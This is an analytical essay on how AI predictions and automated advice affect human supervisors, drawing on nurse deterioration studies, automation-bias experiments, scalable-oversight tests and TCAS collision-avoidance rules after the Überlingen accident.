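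*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), which the researchers wrote for a general audience, gives their main results. Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

These percentages express the change in participants' concern as a share of the gap between their average ratings for emergency and non-emergency patients without AI, not as a share of patients or correct decisions. Suppose unaided participants rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 3 for the others, a gap of four points. A 60% gain would then raise concern for an emergency patient by 2.4 points, to 9.4. A 110% loss would lower it by 4.4 points, to 2.6, which is below the unaided average for non-emergency patients.

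The news release's phrase "over 100% degradation in proper decision making" is easy to misread because the number of correct decisions cannot fall by more than 100%. Participants also rated their concern rather than deciding whether to act. A nurse whose concern falls from 9 to 6 may still call a doctor, but one whose concern falls from 6 to 3 may not. To convert the ratings into hits and misses, a tester would have to set the level of concern at which a nurse should act.

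Nurses' concern is still worth measuring. In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses on four hospital units rated their worry about each patient on a five-point scale, and their ratings predicted deterioration within 24 hours. If a misleading prediction reduces a nurse's worry, the ward may lose a useful warning.

The losses are striking because the algorithm struggled with cases that participants found easy without it, and a person and an algorithm with different weaknesses should make a good team. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of several approaches to such teams, says this school of research aims for a joint result better than either person or machine could achieve alone. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) also treats safety as joint reliability, which depends on the person and the AI making different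 errors.

Suppose a nurse and an AI each miss one emergency in ten, and their errors are unrelated. If the nurse acts whenever either detects a problem, the pair will miss one emergency in 100. But if the nurse, reassured by the AI, misses six in ten of the emergencies that the AI misses, the pair will miss six in 100. That is fewer than the nurse would miss alone, but six times as many as the hospital would expect from testing the two separately.

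### What an average hides

The next table shows invented results for 1,000 patients. The AI's prediction is good for 900 of them, mediocre for 80 and misleading for 20.

| AI's prediction | Patients | Judged correctly without AI | Judged correctly with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 900 | 720 (80%) | 855 (95%) | +135 |
| Mediocre | 80 | 64 (80%) | 64 (80%) | 0 |
| Misleading | 20 | 19 (95%) | 4 (20%) | −15 |
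| All | 1,000 | 803 (80%) | 923 (92%) | +120 |

A hospital that saw only the bottom row would probably buy the AI. It would not learn that nurses now misjudge 16 of the 20 patients in the third row, up from one. If those 20 are emergencies and most of the errors the AI prevents are needless visits to stable patients, the AI may do more harm than good. This happens if each of the 15 new errors is more than nine times as harmful as each of the 135 errors the AI prevents.

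An average also depends on which cases the tester picks. The midpoints of the study's ranges are a 60% gain and a 108% loss. Without the mediocre predictions, the average is a gain of about 52% if 5% of cases are misleading and a loss of 24% if half are, with the same AI and the same nurses. Since Joint Activity Testing selects cases for their difficulty, an average over them would not predict what happens on a ward.

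But a hospital cannot decide from the graph alone either, because it also needs to know how often each kind of prediction occurs and how much harm each error does. Multiplying these together produces an average again, though a weighted one. I therefore take the researchers' argument as a reason to report results separately before combining them. A severe loss on rare cases might rule out one AI, while another AI's benefits might outweigh a similar loss.

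In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images before and after seeing an AI's recommendation, for a total of 1,300 assessments. They corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Reporting only the net gain of 338 would hide those 46 errors. However, in 33 of the 46, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct first answer, so a misleading recommendation cannot explain them. Clinicians who rejected the AI's recommendation reached the right diagnosis in only 33 of 104 cases, so urging staff to overrule this AI more often could easily lead to more wrong diagnoses.

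### Explanations and experience

The annotations made no significant difference when the prediction was also on the screen, although they drew attention to the patient's data and so might have helped participants spot a wrong prediction. Rayo said that the red bar "swept everything else away", and according to the news release, performance collapsed even when the explanatory data did not support the prediction. When the annotations were shown alone, they helped when they were right and hurt when they were wrong, as the predictions did, but the effect was weaker.

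The four set-ups don't show whether the number itself or its presentation misled the nurses, because none of them combined the annotations with a less prominent prediction. The laboratory's own design advice suggests trying a less prominent prediction. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) recommend that designers keep one signal from masking another, which the red bar may well have done. They also recommend annotations that put data in context, since a marathon runner's normal resting heart rate, for example, can set off a hospital alarm. The results with the nurses suggest that such annotations may have little effect when shown with a single dominant score.

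Other studies disagree about whether explanations help. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance with an AI. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations were especially harmful when the AI was wrong, because they made its bad advice more convincing.

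It is also unclear whether licensed nurses resist misleading predictions better than students. The researchers accounted for clinical experience in their analysis, but the 12 nurses judged only ten patients each. If spread evenly over ten cases and four set-ups, their 120 judgments come to three per combination, so even a large advantage on the misleading cases could go undetected. The "nurses" the researchers describe in AI Frontiers are mostly students, who made up 97% of the participants.

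They argue there that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. But two studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues found that experts were less likely than non-experts to follow incorrect advice. Only three of the review's 45 studies recruited nurses, though, so a hospital should test its own staff before relying on their experience as a safeguard.

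Morey, Rayo and Woods think the AI changed how participants assessed the patient. Their follow-up analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. That would be a failure of diagnosis rather than laziness or a conscious decision to let the AI do the work. The comparison with the set-up without AI points to automation bias, though a concern rating is weak evidence of the reasoning behind it.

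### How often predictions mislead

The misleading cases were fairly realistic in that the patients were real and the researchers built the displays to resemble tools that hospitals already use. By contrast, 12 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed used a simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled. But the researchers in the nurse study chose patients to cover the full range of AI performance rather than at random, so even one misleading case in ten may be far more than a nurse would meet at work.

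Emergencies appear to be rare on ordinary wards. Romero-Brufau and colleagues collected records of 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one nursing shift), which included 169 outcome events, or about one in 184 patient-shifts. If an AI missed a fifth of those events and raised a false alarm in 5% of the other patient-shifts, it would wrongly reassure nurses 34 times and wrongly alarm them about 1,550 times. A nurse with five patients would be wrongly reassured about once every 180 shifts.

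The two kinds of misleading prediction therefore need separate tests. False alarms are frequent enough that nurses get used to them and may learn to ignore the AI. A false reassurance might come once a year, after months of correct ones. An experiment with ten patients cannot reproduce those months. It would underestimate the harm if a long run of correct reassurances makes nurses trust the AI more, and overestimate the harm if nurses learn the AI's weaknesses from experience.

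A recent experiment suggests that learning from experience is hard. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed each of 105 physicians 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians decided whether to treat each patient and saw at once whether the patient recovered.

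The nurses gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. Their average rating was 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group, so they overestimated the drug's effectiveness for the "high" group and were nearly right about the "low" group.

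The physicians' own choices help explain why they did not learn from the evidence. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients would recover, but only about 14 of the 30 "low" ones, simply because more of the first group received the drug, so the labels would look accurate. Physicians had to compare treated with untreated patients to discover the mistake, but they left only about three "high" patients untreated. In a second experiment, physicians failed to realise that the drug had no effect.

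Vinas and colleagues withheld patients' histories and other illnesses so that physicians saw only the label, the treatment and the outcome. In practice, doctors know more about their patients, but they also wait longer for outcomes and may never hear about some of them, which makes learning even harder.

### What a ward adds

Participants in the nurse study could not examine the patient or ask a colleague. A nurse who monitors patients from another building is in a similar position, though that nurse could phone the ward. A nurse at the bedside has far more evidence. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, nurses describe noticing how a patient's skin looks or feels, and a health policy researcher points out that an AI cannot see how patients walk or answer questions. UC Davis Health tried a wearable sensor that sent alerts about changes in vital signs, then dropped it after about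 a year. A nurse there said the staff spotted the sickest patients much faster than the device did. The hospital said only that the alerts had no clear advantage over its existing monitoring.

Colleagues can help or make things worse, and Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, experienced both. A hospital AI flagged an elderly woman for possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw from a dialysis catheter that the woman's kidneys were failing and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician overheard them and prescribed a drug that raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid.

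Hart faced both a prediction that did not fit the patient and an order from a colleague. Testers have covertly staged this kind of pressure by giving false orders, but the participants in the nurse study only saw predictions on a screen and risked nothing by disagreeing with the AI. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that only 38% of the 202 nurses surveyed in August 2026 by the market-research firm Black Book Research said they felt safe overriding AI. This is one small survey, but it suggests that a nurse can judge a patient correctly and still follow the AI, and a study that asks only for a concern rating would count that nurse as a success.

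Nurses on a ward therefore have better evidence than participants in the experiment did, but less freedom to act on it. The experiment cannot show which difference matters more. The wider literature does not show this either, since only two of the 45 studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings.

### The requirements for evaluation

Morey, Rayo and Woods conclude from their results that organisations should, at a minimum, measure people and AI together, using a range of challenging cases in which the AI does well, moderately and badly. In AI Frontiers they add that fixing each fault a test uncovers does not make a system safe, because tests will always miss some faults and a fix can introduce new ones. They say evaluations should therefore focus on helping professionals recognise and recover from unexpected failures.

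The case for measuring people and AI together is strong. Separate tests would have suggested that the nurses' strengths made up for the algorithm's weaknesses, when in fact its errors led them to make errors too. But the researchers admit that their method is slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) describes the same difficulty in defence, where most AI needs many test cases but people can work through only a few.

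Recruiting more participants does little to show whether other misleading predictions would do as much harm. That requires more cases, and more varied ones. The researchers' earlier projects mostly had 20 to 30 participants, and Rayo says the 462 in this one give them high confidence in the findings. The larger group does give a more precise estimate of how people respond to these particular patients. But a hospital with a fixed budget might learn more from 100 nurses who each see a different selection from 200 cases than from 400 nurses who all see the same ten.

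Choosing a range of cases is hard because testers must already know where the AI fails. Old records help, since testers can compare the AI's predictions with what happened to the patients. But these records do not include the effects of a new disease or of a monitor the hospital has yet to buy. The researchers accept that no test before deployment can cover everything, so they emphasise recovery.

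However, their own study did not measure recovery directly. A concern rating shows whether someone resisted a misleading prediction at the time of the rating. A nurse who wrongly marks a patient as stable at two o'clock may still notice falling oxygen levels at three. To test for recovery, the tester would have to change the patient's condition during the simulation and record how long the nurse took to abandon the AI's prediction and whom the nurse called.

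The requirements also don't include a pass mark. A hospital could meet all of them by testing 400 nurses with the AI, find a 100% loss on the most misleading cases, and still buy it. The hospital needs a separate limit for each kind of case, for example that nurses with the AI must not miss more emergencies than nurses without it, even when its prediction is wrong. Few tools would meet a limit that strict if other staff respond as these participants did. A hospital that chooses a weaker limit should at least know how often the AI wrongly reassures its nurses.

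## Laboratory experiments that vary time pressure, disagreement and missing knowledge

Morey, Rayo and Woods varied how good the AI's predictions were. Five experiments examine conditions supervisors face that have little to do with the AI's quality, such as a short deadline, advisers who contradict each other, or a subject they know nothing about. Only one varied the time people had to decide and reported what difference it made. Another imposed time limits but did not report results for each limit, and the other three did not vary time.

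### Less time to decide

A partly automated car sometimes asks its driver to take over a decision, and may suggest what to do. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied how drivers respond to such suggestions when they choose a route, overtake or avoid a collision. They ran two simulator experiments with 54 people each. In one, drivers had enough time and the researchers varied the system's accuracy. In the other, they varied the time, keeping it too short for careful thought.

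What a driver should do depends on how reliable the system is and how bad each mistake would be. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked 315 people to rate the gain or loss from various combinations of suggestion and decision on a 21-point scale. They weighted these ratings by the probability p that the system is right:

expected gain = p × (gain if the system is right) + (1 − p) × (gain if it is wrong)

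The best decision is the one with the highest expected gain. The driver's shortfall is that gain minus the expected gain of the decision the driver made.

Suppose the system indicates that the driver need not brake for a vehicle ahead. Driving on gains 1 point if the system is right and loses 10 if it is wrong, because the cars collide. Braking loses 1 point if the system is right and gains 8 if it is wrong. These numbers are invented. If the system is right 95% of the time, driving on has an expected gain of 0.45 and braking has one of −0.55, so the driver should follow the suggestion. If it is right only 80% of the time, driving on has an expected gain of −1.2 and braking has one of 0.8, so the driver should brake anyway. The expected gains are equal when the system is right 90% of the time.

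With more than 3.5 seconds to decide, drivers came close to the best decision by this measure. With less time, they tended to ignore the system's suggestions and make simple, cautious choices, such as always avoiding the collision. In the example, a driver who always brakes does well with the 80% system and badly with the 95% one.

This caution may not carry over to other kinds of supervision, and the driving experiment doesn't show that a rushed payment reviewer will hold a request. A driver in a hurry has an obvious safe default in braking, which takes no longer than driving on. But the payment system in the first section releases every request after 60 seconds, so a reviewer who runs out of time has in effect approved the payment.

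The measure uses ratings from a questionnaire, so it will wrongly count a driver who fears collisions more than the average respondent does as irrational for braking too often. Drivers may also be bolder in a simulator than on a road because nobody gets hurt.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports another experiment with limited time. It compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had either 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail, some of which were partly or completely hidden. In most trials they then received a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

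The main results come from the five easier trials, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 20 of the 516 easier trials with AI advice (3.9%), and members of the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals include trials in which the AI was right. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

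Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. They call this algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust of automated advice, but the figures are hard to accept as they stand. The AI's advice was correct in a random half of trials, or about 258 of the cadets' 516. If cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of all trials, or 229, they turned it down almost nine times out of ten. More likely, the count includes trials in which the cadet had already answered correctly and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change.

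The gap in following wrong advice is more convincing, but its cause is uncertain. In the practice trials, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, which is barely better than guessing. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, and they think military training may explain it. But they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the academy selects its students, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training.

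It also cannot show whether time pressure made anyone more deferential. To test that, the researchers would have to compare responses to the same aircraft, with the same features hidden, under both time limits.

### Advisers that disagree

A supervisor who consults several AIs may receive conflicting guidance. In Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), *More Isn't Always Better*, 348 online workers in Japan each made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their partner again. For each one, they gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Every AI was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70%), and participants' first answers were right about 64% of the time.

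Three AIs helped more than one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% with one AI to 73.7% with three on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Five AIs were not reliably better than one on any task.

Agreement among panel members had a much larger effect on whether people followed the panel. The table covers only panels of three, and only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

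| Task | Kept own right answer, panel unanimous | Kept own right answer, one AI dissented | Switched to panel's right answer, panel unanimous | Switched to panel's right answer, one AI dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

When all three AIs were wrong about someone's income, only about one in five participants who had been right kept their answer, but three in five did when one AI disagreed with the other two (second and third columns). This suggests that dissent can reduce automation bias. However, participants were also much less likely to accept a correction they needed when one AI dissented (last two columns).

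Signal detection theory helps separate these effects. If refusing to follow the panel counts as a stop, the hit rate H is the share of wrong panels that people resisted, and the false-stop rate F is the share of right panels they resisted. For income, a unanimous panel gives H = 21% and F = 10%, so d' is about 0.48 and c about 1.04. With one dissenter, H = 60% and F = 54%, so d' is about 0.15 and c about −0.18. On the other two tasks, d' is between −0.24 and 0.18, whether the panel agreed or not. These figures are rough because they use averages across people, but every d' is low. Participants could hardly tell whether a panel that contradicted them was right, and a dissenting AI made them more likely to resist the panel but no better at judging when it was wrong.

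Their final accuracy in these cases fits this reading. When they initially disagreed with the panel, their final answer was right in 53% to 57% of cases if the panel was unanimous and 47% to 51% if it was divided, although the difference was statistically reliable only for income. Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because unanimous panels were right more often than divided ones.

It is less certain that dissent caused the change. Tsuchiya and Baba assigned people to panel sizes at random, but they did not choose which cases the AIs would disagree on. The AIs probably split on ambiguous profiles and agreed on clear ones, so people may have kept their answers partly because the cases were different. A tester could settle this by showing two groups the same case and adding a dissenting AI for only one group.

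Advice from a closely split panel seems to be the least useful. When a panel of five divided three to two, participants' accuracy did not improve on any of the three tasks, and their confidence fell on two. On the income task, for example, confidence fell from 3.79 to 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 6. When the panel split four to one, accuracy improved on all three tasks.

People can conform because they think the majority is probably right, or because they feel uncomfortable standing apart from it. Tsuchiya and Baba looked for both motives by comparing questionnaire answers with how often participants switched. Those who felt more pressure switched more often in only one of nine groups, and those who thought the AI was more intelligent than they were did so in two. With 18 comparisons, one such result would be likely by chance, so the evidence about motives is weak. Average felt pressure was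 below 1.6 out of 6 in every group. As with the sense of control in Yan's experiment, supervisors' reports of how they feel would be a poor measure of how much the AI sways them.

### Checking answers without the knowledge to judge them

A supervisor with plenty of time and only one adviser may still not know enough to judge the advice. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people check AI systems that know more than they do. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested one simple method with 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and concerned contract law, evidence law, surgery or Lojban, an invented language. The researchers told participants that the AI, a 2023 version of GPT-4, was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.

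For each question, participants estimated the probability of each answer before they saw the AI's response, after they saw it, and after about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received a list of questions, written by the same AI, that they could research to check its answer.

The list did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it, and neither group did better than the AI alone. Specialists who reviewed the lists for the 12 questions the AI got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. If supervisors rely on an AI to tell them how to check it, gaps in its knowledge can affect the check too.

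More worryingly, doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Many took the lack of a contradiction as confirmation. One who had researched a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

A person who looks for a mistake and finds none has some reason to trust the answer more. Suppose an AI gives 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, and a person's research exposes ten of the wrong ones without casting doubt on any right ones. Of the remaining 90 answers, 75 are right, so confidence in each should rise from 75% to 83%. Confidence in the ten exposed answers should fall to zero, so average confidence across all 25 wrong answers should fall to 50%. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose. This suggests that participants missed contradictions, gave too much weight to not finding any, or both.

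Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only 12 wrong answers. An AI may make mistakes on the same questions where online sources are misleading, in which case careful research would mislead people too. Participants could still distinguish right answers from wrong ones somewhat, since their confidence rose less when the AI was wrong.

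*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the same paper, describes ten more people who did the research without seeing any AI answers. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as those who had the AI's help. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, but two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show whether seeing the AI's answer first keeps good researchers from doing better, but a larger experiment could test this directly.

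Even the last 39 participants, who were offered $15 for nearly every correct answer, became more confident in wrong answers after doing research.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers had slightly more encouraging results. Each of 192 people questioned a weaker AI about four problems, and half of them first read arguments that the AI had written for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not and 75% for the AI alone. The arguments did not reliably improve accuracy overall, but people who read them did better on the problems that the AI got wrong. They did not do noticeably worse on the others, unlike participants who faced a divided panel in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment. The comparison is exploratory, and each person saw only one problem that the AI got wrong.

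Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more encouraging experiment from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to an AI beat both the AI alone and people without help. On factual questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average) than those who ended up wrong (5.6), and participants did best when they sent none. This casts doubt on what the experiment had seemed to show, that people could catch an AI's errors by questioning it.

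One explanation is that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answers to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the AI gets 70% right, both on those 40 and on the other 60. Together they score 40 + 42 = 82, which is 12 points more than the AI alone, even though the person never checked any of its answers. The person would add nothing if the AI also got those 40 questions right.

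The number of messages does not prove that this happened, because people may have asked more about harder questions. The pattern was also absent from a second task, in which participants answered questions about long stories they had no time to read in full. Still, before crediting a supervisor with catching errors, a tester should compare the result with what this strategy would achieve. The two experiments by Recchia and colleagues are limited in a narrower way, because they tested only laypeople and simple aids. Specialists, or people who watch two AIs debate over several rounds, might do better.

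### The name on the advice

Labeling advice as AI-generated is itself a form of guidance, because the supervisor learns something about its source. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, published in August 2026, reports an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. The researchers showed them student work with a grade that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had.

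Teachers corrected lenient grades about equally often in both groups, but corrected harsh grades less often if they believed an AI had given them. According to the university, this widened the "grading fairness gap" by 22%. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, thinks people see strictness in an AI as a sign of competence.

A 22% increase in the gap is hard to judge without knowing its original size. A gap of 10 percentage points would grow to about 12, and one of 30 to about 37. The teachers in this comparison also saw only wrong grades, so it shows how often they corrected wrong grades but not how often they would have changed correct ones. The AI label may have made teachers less able to spot grades that were too harsh, or less willing to change harsh grades in general, including deserved ones. A general reluctance to contradict the AI seems unlikely, however, because it should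 have affected the lenient grades too.

The label made no clear difference to how people identified aircraft. Cadets changed their answer in 6.5% of trials when they thought the advice came from an AI and 6.1% when they thought it came from a human analyst. The figures for the public were 12.1% and 11.1%. Cadets changed their answer more often when they read that the adviser had extensive testing and training (8.5% of trials) than when they read that its testing was still under way (4.6%). This information made little difference to the public.

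Tsuchiya and Baba gave the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone. These changes had no measurable effect on accuracy or on how often people followed the majority.

The label may have mattered in one experiment and not in the other because grading leaves teachers room for opinion about how strict to be, whereas each aircraft was either friendly or hostile. The aircraft experiment also did not separate harsh from lenient errors, which have no real equivalent in that task.

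The two experiments also gave different results on who is most at risk. Cadets scored higher than the public on knowledge and experience of AI and followed wrong advice less often. Teachers who felt confident with technology were among the least likely to challenge a harsh grade from the AI, as were younger teachers and those with postgraduate degrees. Feeling confident with technology is different from knowing how AI works, which might explain part of the contrast. But in the aircraft experiment, AI background did not predict errors once the researchers controlled for which group people belonged to. Organisations should therefore be cautious about choosing supervisors for their familiarity with AI.

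### Deference, caution and time

The five experiments do not show that pressure in general makes people defer to machines.

| Experiment | Condition that differed | Change in behaviour | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Less time | More caution, whatever the system suggested | Varied |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets or public | Cadets followed wrong advice less often | 10 or 7 seconds, not reported separately |
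| Tsuchiya and Baba | AIs agreed or disagreed | More deference to a unanimous panel | Not varied |
| Recchia and colleagues | Before or after research | More confidence in the AI, even when it was wrong | About 20 minutes of research |
| Monash Business School | Grade from an AI or a teacher | Fewer corrections of harsh grades from an AI | Not varied |

People deferred more when the advice seemed more authoritative, either because several AIs agreed or because a strict grade came from a machine. In the one experiment that isolated time pressure, people were more cautious under it. None of the five experiments combined authoritative advice with time pressure, so they don't show what a supervisor would do when three AIs agree and there are only five seconds to object. The supervisor might choose caution if stopping is quick and obviously safe, as it often is in a car. If the supervisor must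 first work out what is wrong, following the majority is probably easier.

How much time a supervisor needs also depends on what they can do with it. Drivers needed only a few seconds because they could see the road and knew how harmful a collision would be. The freelancers had 20 minutes for each legal or surgical question, and many still could not find evidence that would have exposed the AI's error. An hour instead of a minute will help the reviewer of the $300 payment if the supplier register is open and the finance manager answers the phone. If neither is available, the extra time may only make the reviewer more certain of the agent's "verified" label.

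## Pilots given opposite orders by a collision-avoidance system and a controller

Airline pilots sometimes have only seconds to act on authoritative advice, a situation that none of the laboratory experiments tested. The advice comes from the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), an airliner's last defence against mid-air collisions. TCAS may issue an instruction to climb just after an air traffic controller has ordered a descent. Aviation has a rule for which instruction takes precedence, and researchers have measured how pilots respond to TCAS in simulators and on ordinary flights.

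### How TCAS and a controller come to disagree

TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, the radio devices that report an aircraft's altitude. *Improving Pilot Understanding of TCAS Through the Traffic Situation Display* (Cleveland, 2013) explains that the system estimates once a second how soon each aircraft will reach its closest point. For example, two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 20 seconds. If the time is short and the vertical gap looks too small, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, which warns the crew about the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells them to climb, descend or level off. It never orders a turn, because its measurements of other aircraft's direction can be off by up to 15 degrees.

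When both aircraft receive a resolution advisory, their TCAS units coordinate so that the two orders move the aircraft apart. The calculation assumes a standard response from each pilot. According to *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool*, the pilot begins to act after five seconds and then changes vertical speed with an acceleration of 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. If TCAS changes the advisory, the pilot has 2.5 seconds to react.

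Controllers work independently of TCAS, using a radar picture that refreshes every few seconds. They usually learn of an advisory only when a pilot reports it. A controller who notices a conflict late may therefore order one manoeuvre when TCAS is about to order another.

*ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes an ATR 72 turboprop and a Boeing 737 converging at about 7,000 feet without good visibility. The controller, who was busy with another conflict, told the 737 to descend when the aircraft were slightly less than five nautical miles apart. A few seconds later, TCAS issued coordinated advisories that told the ATR 72 to descend, so following the controller's order would have sent both aircraft down. Each instruction made sense by itself, like the company's two rules about the $300 payment, but the pilots had no time to ask which one applied.

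### The Überlingen collision and the rule that followed

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were on crossing courses at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) instructed the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's order and the 757's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on board.

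German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev crew's manual stressed the controller's instructions and treated TCAS as an additional aid. So when the controller and TCAS gave opposite orders, the crew had no clear guidance on which to follow.

The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. They would also have missed each other if both crews had given the controller precedence, because the 757 would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended below it. They collided because the crews followed different sources. A precedence rule was therefore worth having even if nobody knew which source was generally better informed, as long as every crew followed the same rule.

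After the accident, ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, made it explicit that TCAS takes priority over the controller. According to a summary of the rule by IATA, the airlines' trade association, pilots follow the resolution advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction. They tell the controller at once, and return to their assigned altitude when TCAS announces that the conflict is over. Ranking TCAS first makes sense because it recalculates every second and coordinates both aircraft, whereas a controller has to talk to the crews one after the other.

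*Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context* (Fleming and Pritchett, 2015) describes compliance with the collision-avoidance system's advisories as mandatory unless the pilot feels that it would conflict with safety. But the US aviation regulator warns, in a circular quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, that a crew that doesn't respond to an advisory effectively takes over responsibility for staying clear of the other aircraft.

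### Staging the conflict in a simulator

In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) report a series of experiments with airline pilots in a flight simulator connected to an air traffic simulator. The pilots flew in a busy stream of arrivals at Dallas-Fort Worth under a controller's direction. The simulator contained a full version of TCAS, and the researchers told pilots to use their best judgment when they met other traffic.

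Such encounters are hard to stage because a pilot who slows down or turns early may never meet the other aircraft. Cleveland, who worked on the simulator, programmed the intruding aircraft to follow paths that reliably triggered particular advisories. The researchers also varied whether the controller told pilots about the other aircraft beforehand. In some encounters, the other traffic did not fly as it should.

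Pritchett and Fleming reported in a conference talk that pilots complied fully with the advisory in 68% of runs, and that on average they complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration. Noncompliance by the same pilots therefore looks like a serious problem when counted by run, but hardly a problem when measured by time.

The figures are consistent if most departures were short. If pilots complied 100% of the time in 68% of runs, compliance in the remaining runs must average about 89%, which means fewer than three seconds out of compliance in a 25-second advisory. That average probably excludes the time pilots need to react, since a five-second delay alone would reduce compliance in a 25-second advisory to 80%. Despite the high average, a few pilots could have flown the wrong way for most of an advisory, and those runs matter most for safety.

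Training was one possible remedy. In its guidance note *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, the UK aviation regulator, the CAA, links several early operational problems with these systems to deficient crew training. Fleming and Pritchett argue that ordinary training presents TCAS advisories as isolated events, without the traffic and radio calls that surround them in flight. In their own programme, pilots used the integrated simulator to practise with conflicting information from TCAS and the controller.

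Eighteen airline pilots completed the training and then flew 12 encounters. They disconnected the autopilot and reached compliance sooner than 16 pilots without the training, and they strayed less from their altitude. They also complied more when TCAS and the controller disagreed. But across all encounters, the share of time in compliance did not differ significantly between the groups. Where pilots already comply for nearly the whole advisory, that measure has little room to improve, so response time and compliance during conflicts are more informative.

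The effect of training is somewhat uncertain because the two groups came from separate experiments, as Fleming and Pritchett (2013) explain in *Examining an improved pilot training program for TCAS*. Other differences between those experiments could have contributed to the apparent effect. The trained pilots had also just spent a session on TCAS and would have expected to need it, so it is unclear whether they would respond as well a year later, on a flight where nothing had gone wrong for hours.

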